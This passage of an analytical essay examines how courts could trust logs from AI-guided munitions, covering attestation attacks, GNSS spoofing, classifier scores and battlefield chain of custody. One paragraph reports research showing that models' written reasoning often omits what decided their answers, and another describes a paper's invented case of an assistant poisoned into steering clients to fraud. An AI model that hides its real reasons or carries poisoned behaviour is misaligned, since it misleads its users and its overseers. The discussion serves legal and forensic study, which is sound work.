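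More failures followed in 2026. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described an attack on AMD's Milan processors that needs no physical equipment and recovers the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, an attacker with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips, and AMD has patched the initial weakness. But a patch cannot replace a secret built into the silicon, so reports from a previously attacked chip would remain doubtful. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another physical attack, which feeds old encrypted data back to the processor.

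Attestation has another weakness that attackers can exploit without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. An attacker can have a genuine machine respond to the checks while the user's data goes to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, because attestation shows which software is running but not where the machine is. In the minibus case, an untouched munition in a depot might respond to the verifier's checks in place of the one in the air.

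These attacks were on servers. A loitering munition would more likely have a small processor or a dedicated security chip, some of which have much better defences against physical attack. The results are a reason for a court to ask how much it would cost to extract a key from the particular chip in the munition, though they do not show that those chips are insecure.

Nikon's cameras failed in another way, without anyone stealing a key. In August 2025, the company released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Eight days later, on 4 September, it confirmed a fault, according to the company's email to customers in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that a feature for combining exposures could make the camera sign an image it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems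 Alone* (2025) shows one result, an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The picture passed the check because the camera's signature on it was genuine.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. The company then revoked every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the false images. Revocation works only if the person checking an image also checks whether its certificate was revoked, and it cannot separate the false images from genuine ones signed with the same certificates. If experts found a similar fault in a munition's camera during a trial, they would have to reconsider every video from that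 model, including videos that could clear an accused.

Signatures can also become unreliable over time. In December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies have not disclosed the details and see no immediate threat to the public. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a very common signature method. The companies say the findings do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

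A signature method that is secure on the day of a strike may be broken before the war crimes trial. The crimes in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona case dated from 2013 and 2014, more than a decade before the judgment. If anyone can forge a munition's signature by the time of the trial, the signature proves little by itself. A hash lodged with a witness on the day of the strike would still show that the log existed then, because hash functions are separate from signature methods. The army could also use one of the newer standard signature methods, such as ML-DSA, from the start. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so sending one signed summary a second would need about 20 kbit/s, which is still far less than video.

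### A munition the enemy captures

Attestation is designed to work even when an adversary has the device, so it suits captured munitions fairly well. Suppose a munition lands without exploding and enemy soldiers recover it. If they can extract its key, they can sign a false log showing that it attacked a hospital. Otherwise, any log they invent will fail the signature check, and if they pass an authentic log to a prosecutor, the signature will show that they did not alter it.

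The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency. In October 2026, it said hackers had stolen the key for checking whether its wallets were genuine, so counterfeits could pass the check. The company decided to destroy 18,835 devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). An army should therefore give each munition its own key and record when it loses one. A court could then treat anything signed with that key after the loss as suspect. A forged log of an earlier flight would also lack the summaries that a witness received at the time.

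If the enemy captures a munition and its log shows that the operator ignored a warning, the army may also claim that the enemy extracted the key and forged the log. The court would need to know whether the log's hash reached a witness before the capture, and whether anyone has ever extracted a key from that type of chip.

### An army that issues its own keys

The army in the minibus case can forge a log without extracting a key from a chip. If it acts as its own endorser, it can generate a new key on a laptop, sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to munition 1,234, and sign an invented log with that key. If it also supplies the reference values, it can add the hash of a doctored detection program to the approved list. Every check will succeed, however well the chips resist attack, because the army decides which keys and hashes the verifier accepts.

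Attestation requires a court to trust whoever controls the root of trust. Enemy soldiers who capture a munition don't control its root of trust, so they have to defeat the hardware to falsify the log. A suspect army is a harder problem when it controls both the munition and the root of trust. The hardware still protects the log from others, but not from the army, which is the party most likely to falsify it.

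Owners often have good reason to run their own endorser. Birkholz and colleagues point out that people with physical access to a device can attack it in many ways, so a company may want to trust only machines on its own premises. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly responds to attacks like TEE.fail by having an organisation vouch for the machines it manages. This assumes that the organisation is trustworthy and that the attacker cannot physically reach those machines. In the minibus case the organisation itself may be the attacker, so its endorsement gives a court no extra assurance.

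Forgery would be harder if an outside chip maker held the root key, because the army could not issue a certificate for a chip that did not exist. It would have to extract a real chip's own key, and it would have plenty of time and money, and plenty of chips to practise on. The court would also have to trust the chip maker, which might sell to the army or be subject to its government's orders.

An army could give an outsider the public key of every munition before the fighting starts. It could not then invent a munition after a strike, but it could still forge logs if it had kept copies of the secret keys. RFC 9334 notes that a factory that generates keys outside the device has to copy them onto it, so a copy exists elsewhere at least briefly. If the chip generates its own key and never releases it, there is no copy to keep. But an army that designs its own chips could build in a way to read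 the key, and an inspector might not find it.

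## What can an untampered log still get wrong?

Suppose the munition in the minibus case wrote the log, an outside witness received the log's summaries on time, and attestation shows that the munition was running the approved software. The log is then authentic and has integrity, but may still be unreliable. A hash protects false readings as well as true ones, and false readings can come from the satellite receiver, the clock, the camera or the detection program.

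### False positions

Satellite receivers calculate position and time from faint radio signals. Jamming drowns out these signals and usually leaves a gap in the record. Spoofing broadcasts stronger, counterfeit signals that cause nearby receivers to calculate a false position. These receivers keep producing positions that look normal, and the log stores them.

In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. Its reported positions had jumped onto a straight line away from its real route. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for similar patterns in the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a ship if, for half an hour, at least 70% of its reports showed it on land, moving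 faster than 60 knots, or more than 5 kilometres from its predicted course. They then looked for areas where many ships reported false positions at the same time, since a faulty receiver affects only one ship.

They found 31 such areas, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where false tracks from January 2025 matched the *Antonia*'s latitude to five decimal places, or about a metre. These errors are far larger than ordinary ones. According to Raymaker and colleagues, severe solar storms shift positions by tens of metres, and signals bouncing off nearby surfaces shift them by a few hundred at most.

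A court would have more trouble with a small shift. Suppose the crew set the munition to search a road beside a barracks, and spoofing moved it 300 metres off course, over a village street. The log would show it above the intended road. The method used for ships would miss this, because the shift was under 5 kilometres and the flight lasted only 10 minutes.

Other measurements can expose a false position. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines airliners that reported flying in circles over Russia when they were somewhere else. Altitude from satellite navigation may jump during spoofing while altitude from air pressure does not, so a sudden difference between the two is a warning sign. Ground stations can also locate an aircraft by comparing when its radio transmissions reach each of them, whatever position it reports.

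Motion sensors give another check on a logged position. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which studied how spoofing affects airliners, reports that newer navigation systems compute one position that uses satellite data and another from motion sensors alone. The second drifts, but spoofing does not affect it. If a munition logged only the first, a court could not compare the two.

The owner of a record can also falsify a position before the log stores it. The *Hyperion*, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported nothing unusual. Raymaker and colleagues concluded that the ship was probably falsifying its own reports. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Ramps Up GPS Spoofing to Conceal Movements of Shadow Fleet*, a Ukrainian navy spokesman, who is not a neutral source, said that another vessel appeared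 to have loaded "somewhere in a forest", and that the aim was to stop anyone proving which port it had used. An army could falsify its own munition's position in the same way. Comparing that position with data from nearby receivers would help only if some of the receivers belonged to someone else.

### Clocks that disagree

Satellite signals also set clocks. In March 2026, interference disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in and around the Persian Gulf. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) notes that ships also use GPS to synchronise their onboard clocks. One airliner's clocks jumped forward by years, according to The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024).

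A clock jump of years is obvious, and a witness that recorded when each summary arrived could correct it. A two-second error is easier to miss, and ordinary drift can cause one. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day.

In the minibus case, the logged time between the operator seeing the vehicle and approving the strike was half a second. Suppose the ground station timed the image and the munition timed the approval. If the munition's clock was two seconds slow, the operator had 2.5 seconds. If it was two seconds fast, the approval came before the image appeared.

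Two devices can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The station sends a message at t₁ on its own clock. The munition receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on its clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ on the station's clock. If messages take equally long in both directions, the munition's clock is ahead by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

With times of 10.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 10.3 seconds, the result is −2, so the munition's clock is two seconds slow. The messages spent 0.2 seconds in transit in total, so the result is wrong by at most 0.1 seconds, even if one direction took longer than the other. If both logs recorded these exchanges, an expert could put their entries on one timeline.

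### Faulty sensors and staged scenes

Sensors can fail without leaving a gap in the log. A camera may freeze while the software keeps storing the same image with new timestamps. Navigation systems can also fill in missing measurements with estimates. Lo and colleagues describe a ship entering the Polish port of Gdynia whose reported positions bunched together in one area and then jumped to the port. They suspect that its system was "coasting", or estimating its position without satellite fixes. An investigator can separate measurements from estimates only if the log marks the estimates.

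A working camera may also film a deception. Armies have long used decoys, and Wells warns that an enemy who knows an AI system's weaknesses could design inputs to exploit them without its operators noticing. Someone could also stage the aftermath, as Wagner Group fighters did with a mass grave at Gossi in Mali. If soldiers put rifles beside the dead before a second drone arrived, that drone would accurately record rifles that the dead had not been carrying.

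### What does "truck, 0.91" mean?

The entry "truck, 0.91" records only the detection program's output. The Justice Speakers Institute similarly treats a facial recognition match in American courts as an assessment of probability, not an identification, and argues that a party offering one should have to disclose the system's error rate.

Many classifiers compute a raw score for each of their labels, then convert these scores into fractions that add up to 1. A classifier with no label for minibuses still divides the full 1 among the labels it has. It could therefore output "truck, 0.91" for a minibus because the minibus looked more like a truck than like a tank.

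Even a tested score can mislead, because its accuracy depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. Suppose the testers used equal numbers of military trucks and minibuses, and 91% of the vehicles that scored 0.91 as trucks were trucks. The odds that such a vehicle was a truck were then 91 to 9, or about 10 to 1. If the road in the minibus case carried 49 minibuses for every military truck, the odds fall to about 10 to 49, or a chance of about 17%, even if each type looks just as it did in the tests.

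Fifty frames labelled "truck" in half a second are weaker evidence than they seem, because the frames are nearly identical. If the program mislabelled the first one, it would probably mislabel the rest for the same reason.

### Reasons that are not causes

Some AI systems also generate reasons for their outputs, but a plausible reason can have little to do with how the system produced the output. A court could easily take a log entry such as "truck, because of open cargo bed" as an account of how the software classified the object.

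*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and neither is a weapon's detection program, but the experiment shows that a written explanation can omit what decided the answer.

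Experts can also analyse a model from the inside, for example by calculating which parts of an image or which training examples most influenced an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to treat these results as indicators, not proof of cause. In large models the techniques are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. A more direct test is to blank out the supposed cargo bed and run the image again. If the program still outputs "truck, 0.91", the cargo bed was not needed for that result.

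### What the log leaves out

A log can contain every entry its designers specified and still lack the one investigators need. If the munition saves only detections that score above 0.5, it will discard a detection of a "person" that scores 0.4. Every hash will still match, because the software never wrote that entry. The log also cannot show that the munition detected a child if its software has no label for children.

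Records may be thinnest when events are most serious. Using data from passing airliners, Lo and colleagues saw spoofing near the India-Pakistan border almost every day from the end of May 2024, but none from late April to early May 2025, a period of air combat between the two countries. The spoofing probably continued, but airliners were avoiding the area and so didn't record it.

In AI systems, the most revealing data may also be the shortest-lived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The intermediate values in a processor's memory come first, because the next calculation may overwrite them, followed by the exact input that the software assembled for the model. Both are usually lost unless someone arranged to save them before the incident. Training data lasts longest, but it usually stays with the developer. A court should therefore ask for the rules that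 determined what the munition saved, as well as the log. Without them, it cannot tell whether a warning missing from the log never occurred or was not saved.

### One expert for each system?

These errors are harder to trace when one AI system's output becomes another's input. Chris Jenks and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, describe such a case in Articles of War's *Year Ahead*. An AI control system uses data from other sensors to decide where an unmonitored drone flies and when it films. Software then enhances the images, perhaps by sharpening them, and facial recognition may put a name to someone in them. A prosecutor wants to use the result in a war crimes trial.

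Each step can pass an error to the next. The control system may have sent the drone to film only one side of a fight. Sharpening software may add detail that the camera didn't record, and the facial recognition program may then match a face to that invented detail. If each of the three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time.

Jensen and Makayla Beitler later suggested calling several expert witnesses, each qualified to explain one part of the arrangement. Wells finds this persuasive but notes that no court has tested it. Using several experts would help because few people understand drone control, image enhancement and facial recognition equally well, and the defence could question each expert about known faults.

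The weakness is where one system's output becomes another's input. One expert could truthfully testify that the enhancement software makes pictures clearer to people, and another that the facial recognition program does well on ordinary photographs, but neither would have tested that program on enhanced ones. Alexander (2026), writing about AI evidence in American courts, raises the related problem that when several inputs feed one system, it is unclear what a reliability test should measure.

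Other scholars would rely less on experts chosen by the parties. Paul Grimm, a former American federal judge, and colleagues argue that a judge need not understand every detail of a system if independent testers have rigorously checked it. Sabine Gless and colleagues would have the court appoint the expert. The draft American Rule 707 goes further and would allow evidence without any live expert. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that the rule treats machines as replacements for human witnesses.

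Beitler and Jensen's plan would work better if it added a witness who had tested the whole sequence on scenes with known answers. The defence would also need to run its own tests. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* argues for rights to obtain the government's evidence and to contest it, but an expert who is allowed to see only a classified summary can do little of either.

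### Running the system again

Experts can test more with a preserved system than with testimony. How much they learn depends on their access, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their model of an investigation by level of access. With "white-box" access, investigators have the AI model and its training data. With "grey-box" access, they have the logs and settings but not the model's internals. With "black-box" access, they can observe only the system's inputs and outputs.

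The paper's invented example is a financial assistant, built on a language model, that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider concludes with high confidence that corrupted training examples caused this. The firm using the assistant can use its logs to rule out some causes, and reaches a finding with medium confidence. An outside regulator can show that the behaviour was harmful but not what caused it, partly because the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a range of real investigations.

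In the minibus case, a tribunal with only the log would have grey-box access. If the army also handed over the detection model, and the model labelled the stored video "truck" again, that would suggest a repeatable weakness rather than a temporary fault in the munition's processor. An expert could then test the model on videos of other minibuses. If it mislabelled many of them, a prosecutor could ask whether the commander had seen test results showing the same problem.

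A replay may also give a different result even if everyone has been honest. Besides the rounding and random seeds discussed earlier, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list preprocessing and the state of connected tools among the things a replay may depend on. The munition's program may have processed raw images, while the log kept only compressed video. It may also have combined each image with data from earlier ones that was never saved. A different label in the re-run is therefore a reason to look for missing data before accusing anyone of forgery.

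### Trusting the output too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and check it too little. It could affect the operator who approved the strike and later the judges who read the log. Wells cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

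A later experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), used a task much closer to the operator's. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

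This complicates the usual remedy, which is to train judges to watch for automation bias. Wells suggests that such training can reduce the bias at least somewhat, but a short course might move a judge from knowing nothing to knowing a little. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot fully prevent the bias, and that experts have it too. But showing people a system's actual failures during training made them check it more. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

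Judges already have to give written reasons, which may help. A court could also have its expert demonstrate the detection program's mistakes, including minibuses it labelled as trucks, before anyone shows the judges the entry from the strike. None of these experiments tested judges in a war crimes trial, so it is uncertain how well these measures would work.

### What would a perfect log settle?

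Suppose the minibus log is complete by its own rules, unaltered and correctly timed, and the court has the software that produced it.

| A perfect log would settle | It would not settle |
|---|---|
| Which position the munition computed | Whether the munition was really there |
| That the program output "truck, 0.91" | What the vehicle was, or who was inside |
| When the image reached the operator's screen | Whether the operator looked at it or had doubts |
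| Which user account sent the approval, and when | Who was at the controls, or what anyone said in the room |
| Which model and settings the munition used | Why the commander chose them, or knew of their faults |

An entry that is wrong about what was on the road can still be good evidence of what the operator believed. If the screen showed "truck, 0.91", the prosecutor would need evidence that the operator knew not to trust the label, such as a radio warning about civilian traffic or earlier strikes in which the same label had been wrong.

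## What happens to the record between the battlefield and the courtroom?

Even an accurate log helps a court only if someone recovers it, copies it without changing it and can later explain where it has been. Suppose in the minibus case the army had also sent up a small reconnaissance drone, which filmed the strike and then crashed in enemy-held territory, where soldiers found it. Its memory may hold a flight log and video that a prosecutor will want years later.

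### Recovery

Soldiers have other duties besides collecting evidence. According to Wells, a unit may have only five to ten minutes at a site before it must move, and soldiers might not photograph an item where it lay or note exactly where they found it. *Using Battlefield Evidence in Atrocity Crime Cases* (Borene, Khekalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Sloviansk, in eastern Ukraine, much of the evidence of crimes by Igor Girkin's Russian-backed forces disappeared because the first Ukrainian troops to enter the city did not document it properly. Journalists had recorded some of the material, and prosecutors later used it.

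The United Nations' counter-terrorism office and the international police organisation (UNOCT and INTERPOL, 2023) wrote a guide for people in these soldiers' position. It classifies drones as digital devices and divides the work into arrival, triage, packaging and transport. In triage, soldiers decide which devices to take but do not open any files.

Those who recover the drone also have to cut it off from its owner, who might still be able to wipe it by radio. A Faraday bag, made of conductive material such as metal mesh, blocks radio signals. Switching the drone off is cheaper, but could lose any data it has not yet saved. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process* (Roder, Choo and Le-Khac, 2018) therefore advises considering how the drone stores its data before deciding whether to switch it off.

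The procedure has 20 steps. In the early ones, the examiner checks whether the drone is in a numbered, tamper-proof bag that shows who seized it, when and where. The examiner then photographs the drone from every side, with a radio-controlled clock in the picture, and checks whether anyone has already looked for fingerprints and DNA. Fingerprints and DNA matter more for a drone than for a phone, because a drone's memory often contains nothing that identifies its owner.

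### Copying the memory card

Plugging a memory card into an ordinary computer can change it, for example by updating the dates on its files. A write-blocker is a device or program that lets a computer read the card but not write to it. With one in place, the examiner makes a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes the space where deleted files may survive. The examiner hashes the card and the image, checks that the hashes match, and then works only on copies.

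Borene and colleagues recommend computing the hash immediately and entering it in the custody log. A useful acquisition record for the crashed drone would also give the card's serial number, the slot it came from, the version of the copying program and any errors. Their guide still lists the broken MD5 function alongside SHA-256, so an examiner who follows it should choose SHA-256.

If a curious soldier had already put the card in a laptop and deleted a video, the matching hashes would not reveal it.

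Memory soldered inside the drone is harder to copy. The examiner may have to switch the drone on and connect to it, and its software may then write new data. Roder and colleagues think any two such examinations are unlikely to give identical results. A later mismatch would therefore not prove tampering, but the examiner has to be able to explain what changed. As a last resort, the examiner can remove the chip and read it directly, but this can destroy the chip.

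### The Phantom's last flight

Roder and colleagues tried their procedure on a DJI Phantom 3, a popular consumer drone. It had a broken propeller, and its camera was missing, along with the card that normally holds the pictures. A 4-gigabyte card remained on the main circuit board. Somebody had tied what looked like fishing line between the landing struts, perhaps to carry a load.

EnCase, a commercial forensic program, copied the memory card, and the hashes matched. It could list the flight logs and their dates but could not decode them. DatCon, a free program for reading these logs, decoded all but the last, which the card's directory listed as zero bytes. An examiner who trusted the directory would have reported the final flight missing.

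The file did contain data, but the crash had left it open, because the Phantom closes a log only when it starts the next one. The researchers put a clone of the card into the drone, which left the original unchanged, and switched the drone on and off again to make it close the file. DatCon could then read the final flight and produced a spreadsheet of positions, heights and battery levels, as well as a route that could be plotted on a map.

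This was clever, but it meant that the drone's own software finished writing the most important record after the crash. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask what else the software had written. Another expert could answer that by comparing the finished file with the version in the image made before the restart. The published account does not mention a write-blocker, and there was no record of who had seized the drone or where. Both omissions would matter in a trial, though they matter little in a demonstration.

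Switching the device on to close a file may also fail on a weapon. A military drone might erase its memory if it starts up without the right key, and nobody should switch on a munition with a live warhead.

### Decoding

Roder and colleagues warn that programs written by enthusiasts have rarely been validated for forensic use and may give incomplete or corrupted results. They recommend checking the output with a second tool. This helps only if the two tools were written independently, because programs that share code will also share its mistakes. A better test would be to fly another drone of the same model along a surveyed route, decode its log and compare the result with the route.

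Military log formats have no community of hobbyists working to decode them, so the only working decoder may belong to the manufacturer or to the army under suspicion. As the Danish phone data showed, a conversion program can leave out a lot of data without anyone noticing. In the minibus case, a court would need the raw file, the decoder and a description of the format, as well as the readable version.

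### What the official guidance asks of armies

Eurojust (2020), the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, surveyed 27 national authorities about battlefield evidence. None reported that its law explicitly prohibited such evidence. Their difficulties were mostly practical. In one country, the evidence arrived after the trial court had ruled, and the appeal court could not consider it because it was new. In another, foreign partners had sent the same information to several agencies, which duplicated each other's work until the country made its military intelligence service the single point of entry.

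Several countries complained that armies classify too much. One now declassifies raw material as standard, although details of how soldiers found it may stay secret. This only partly solves the problem for a drone log, because investigators need those details to connect the file to the crash site. Eurojust's respondents similarly said that raw material is more valuable as evidence when it comes with more context.

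The best example of record-keeping in the Council of Europe's *Comparative Practices on the Use of Information Collected in Conflict Zones* (2024) came from the FBI, which gave one country a computerised history of recovered weapons and explosives. The history listed how each item was found, who had handled it, what tests it had undergone and where it had gone. Too much time had passed to trace everyone involved, so prosecutors applied to use the history itself as evidence. According to the same survey, a detailed FBI report on bomb parts recovered in Afghanistan years earlier was instrumental in getting Khalid Ali's fingerprint admitted at his 2018 trial in Britain.

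According to a Council of Europe guide, custody records matter most for objects that look alike, such as phones, and less for documents whose contents can be checked independently. Mass-produced drones also look alike, so soldiers should record each drone's serial number at the scene. The guide also suggests that investigators re-examine the original device where they can. Italian authorities did this with the phones of a woman accused of joining Islamic State, after the FBI supplied the phones along with its own analysis. If the people who collected an item cannot testify, a colleague may be able to explain their organisation's usual procedures.

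The underlying Council of Europe recommendation calls for training and clear procedures, but states that collecting evidence should not impair soldiers' main tasks. Ukraine has gone further than most countries. Its drone forces have a department that gathers information on violations, mainly through digital forensics and open sources. *New Guide*, an announcement by ULAG, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry and security service have endorsed Borene and colleagues' guide for training. ULAG is the Ukrainian legal group that co-produced the guide.

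Borene and colleagues also want Ukrainian law to presume that battlefield evidence is admissible if soldiers collected it under standard protocols. That would reward careful collection, but soldiers who follow a protocol are still not neutral. In the minibus case, the soldiers who recovered the drone are at war with the army whose crime it may prove. The U.S. government's *Non-Binding Guiding Principles on Use of Battlefield Evidence* (2021) is more cautious. It says that in some legal systems battlefield evidence will probably serve as a lead that investigators must authenticate and probably corroborate.

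Nearly all of this advice comes from terrorism cases, in which an army hands over what it took from an enemy, so it is much less useful when the record comes from the army's own weapon. Even sharing between allies has gaps. Wells notes that NATO has policies and systems for sharing biometric data with police but nothing equivalent for drone footage. Eurojust's *Battlefield Evidence* (2025), a newer booklet for prosecutors and judges, covers new technologies, access to evidence and its use in court.

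### Records that went missing

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s struck an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry later reported that video of the strike had been lost. In January 2025 an independent commission published its report on the attack without having seen the video, which the ministry found soon afterwards.

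A finding that a file is "lost" is only as reliable as the search for it. In the minibus case, a court told that the munition's video no longer exists could ask which servers, laptops and backup tapes the army searched, who searched them, and when the army last knew where the file was. Military video rarely exists in only one copy, since pilots, intelligence analysts and allied headquarters may each keep their own.

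A British case raises the more serious possibility that records are destroyed deliberately. In 2016 the Royal Military Police wanted to examine a server at special forces headquarters as part of an investigation into whether special forces had unlawfully killed people in Afghanistan. The BBC reported in 2022 that staff there had permanently deleted an unknown quantity of data shortly before the investigators arrived, although the police had told them to preserve it. A public inquiry into the killings, chaired by Lord Justice Haddon-Cave, has been examining what happened to the server.

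Investigators who announce a visit and wait for the owner to prepare the server run a large risk of losing files. Copying the whole server on the first day, or at least having an outsider seal it, would be safer. If hashes of the files were already stored elsewhere, investigators could also tell how many files were missing, though not what they contained.

Investigators can recover a record that its keeper says it cannot find, as they did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car sent Tesla crash data, including video, and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' side that it could not find the data.

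Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the memory's index, and the contents survive until something overwrites them. After a Tesla crash, an expert hired by the victims' side copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer, recovered the crash data and found signs that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the uploaded data on its servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

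In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal. An appeal is unlikely to change the forensic lesson that the physical device can expose a mistaken or false account of what data the company holds. The victims' side could expose Tesla's account because the computer had survived and they could get access to it. A munition that explodes leaves no second copy of the data, so for the minibus strike the ground station would be the machine to seize.

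### Arrival at the court

If the soldiers' government decides to send the drone's data to the International Criminal Court, it could do so directly or through OTPLink, the prosecutor's online portal. The files then go into Project Harmony, an evidence system that the prosecutor's office has been building since 2022. According to Wells, both systems use artificial intelligence. Project Harmony's functions include pattern identification, translation and transcription, according to Quick.

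The office needs such tools. According to Quick, the non-profit archive Mnemonic saved more than 500,000 videos in the eight weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, more than any team of lawyers could watch. But a machine transcript or translation is a new record that may contain errors of its own. If software transcribed the operator's "not clear" as "now clear", a search for warnings would miss it. The system should therefore link every transcript to the untouched original and record which version of the software produced the transcript.

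Evidence can also be stolen or changed on a court's own computers. In September 2023, the ICC suffered a cyberattack that it described as targeted, sophisticated and aimed at espionage. In June 2025, it announced a second sophisticated attack, which it said it had contained. Although a spy's aim is to read files, an intruder with enough access might also be able to alter them. If a file and its hash are in the same system, the intruder could replace both.

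With little effort, the court could give the sender a signed receipt with the hash of everything it received. The sender could later check that the file in the courtroom was the same one. The receipt would not prevent theft, and Wells expects theft to make governments more reluctant to share secret material. A state deciding whether to send military video may worry more about a leak than about alteration.

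### What did Starling Lab and Hala Systems register?

Starling Lab, a research centre founded by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, has tried to make such protection independent of any single institution. On 10 June 2022, it and Hala Systems, a company that builds warning systems for civilians, sent the ICC prosecutor a file on five attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine, between 2 and 16 March. The USC Shoah Foundation's press release, *Starling Lab and Hala Systems file Cryptographic Submission of Evidence*, calls it the first submission of its kind to any court.

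All the evidence was open-source material, mostly from Telegram, with supporting posts from Twitter, YouTube and other sites. Investigators saved more than a gigabyte of web pages. They registered metadata for each item on seven blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, and stored the files on two decentralised storage networks, Filecoin and Storj. They used digital tokens to track which investigators had custody of the material and access to it.

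If the registered metadata included a hash of each file, a matching file must have existed by the date of registration. Using seven blockchains makes the proof less dependent on any one blockchain. But registration cannot show that a Telegram video was genuine when investigators saved it, or that it was filmed at that school on that day. The investigators still had to establish this by comparing sources. The press release's claim that the process lets prosecutors prove there was no tampering "from the field to the courtroom" is therefore too strong. The process protected the record only from the time investigators captured a web page, and the person who filmed the damage might have edited the video before posting it.

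Hala's earlier work in Syria started closer to the event. Its Sentry system combined reports from human observers with data from ground sensors to warn people of air strikes. ConsenSys' *Hala Systems*, a promotional page by the company that built the blockchain part, says the system hashed the time, place and content of each report and put the hash on Ethereum. Hala owned the data, so someone could have accused it of changing a report later. It could use a promptly recorded hash to rebut that accusation.

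ConsenSys accepts that a sensor could malfunction and relies on social media posts and news reports to confirm that an attack took place. It says Hala can now prove the integrity of its data at the ICC, but names no case in which Hala has done so.

No court is known to have ruled on either system. The Kharkiv file was a communication under Article 15 of the Rome Statute, which lets the prosecutor receive information from outside sources but does not put that information before a judge. The ICC's public arrest warrants in its Ukraine investigation concern other alleged crimes, such as the deportation of children and attacks on the electricity grid. Judges may welcome the method, or they may consider it unnecessarily elaborate for proving undisputed facts.

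### How proofs age

The American aerial images of Srebrenica were 17 years old when judges relied on them to convict Tolimir. A digital record kept that long needs more care than a printed photograph. An archive has to keep several copies, check them against their hashes and move them to new hardware before the old hardware fails. For the minibus log, it would also need to preserve the decoder and a computer that can run it. Decentralised storage does not remove this work, since Filecoin's storage contracts run for fixed terms and someone must renew them. The work also needs lasting funding. The FTX Foundation, an early supporter of Starling's Ukraine project, was linked to a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt five months after the Kharkiv submission.

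The cryptography used to protect a record can also become less secure over time. Quick notes that the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, exploited MD5's weakness to forge digital signatures. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, which many people had adopted to replace MD5. As with MD5, the attack works only if the attacker prepares both files in advance, so an old hash from a neutral witness can keep some value after experts have declared the function broken.

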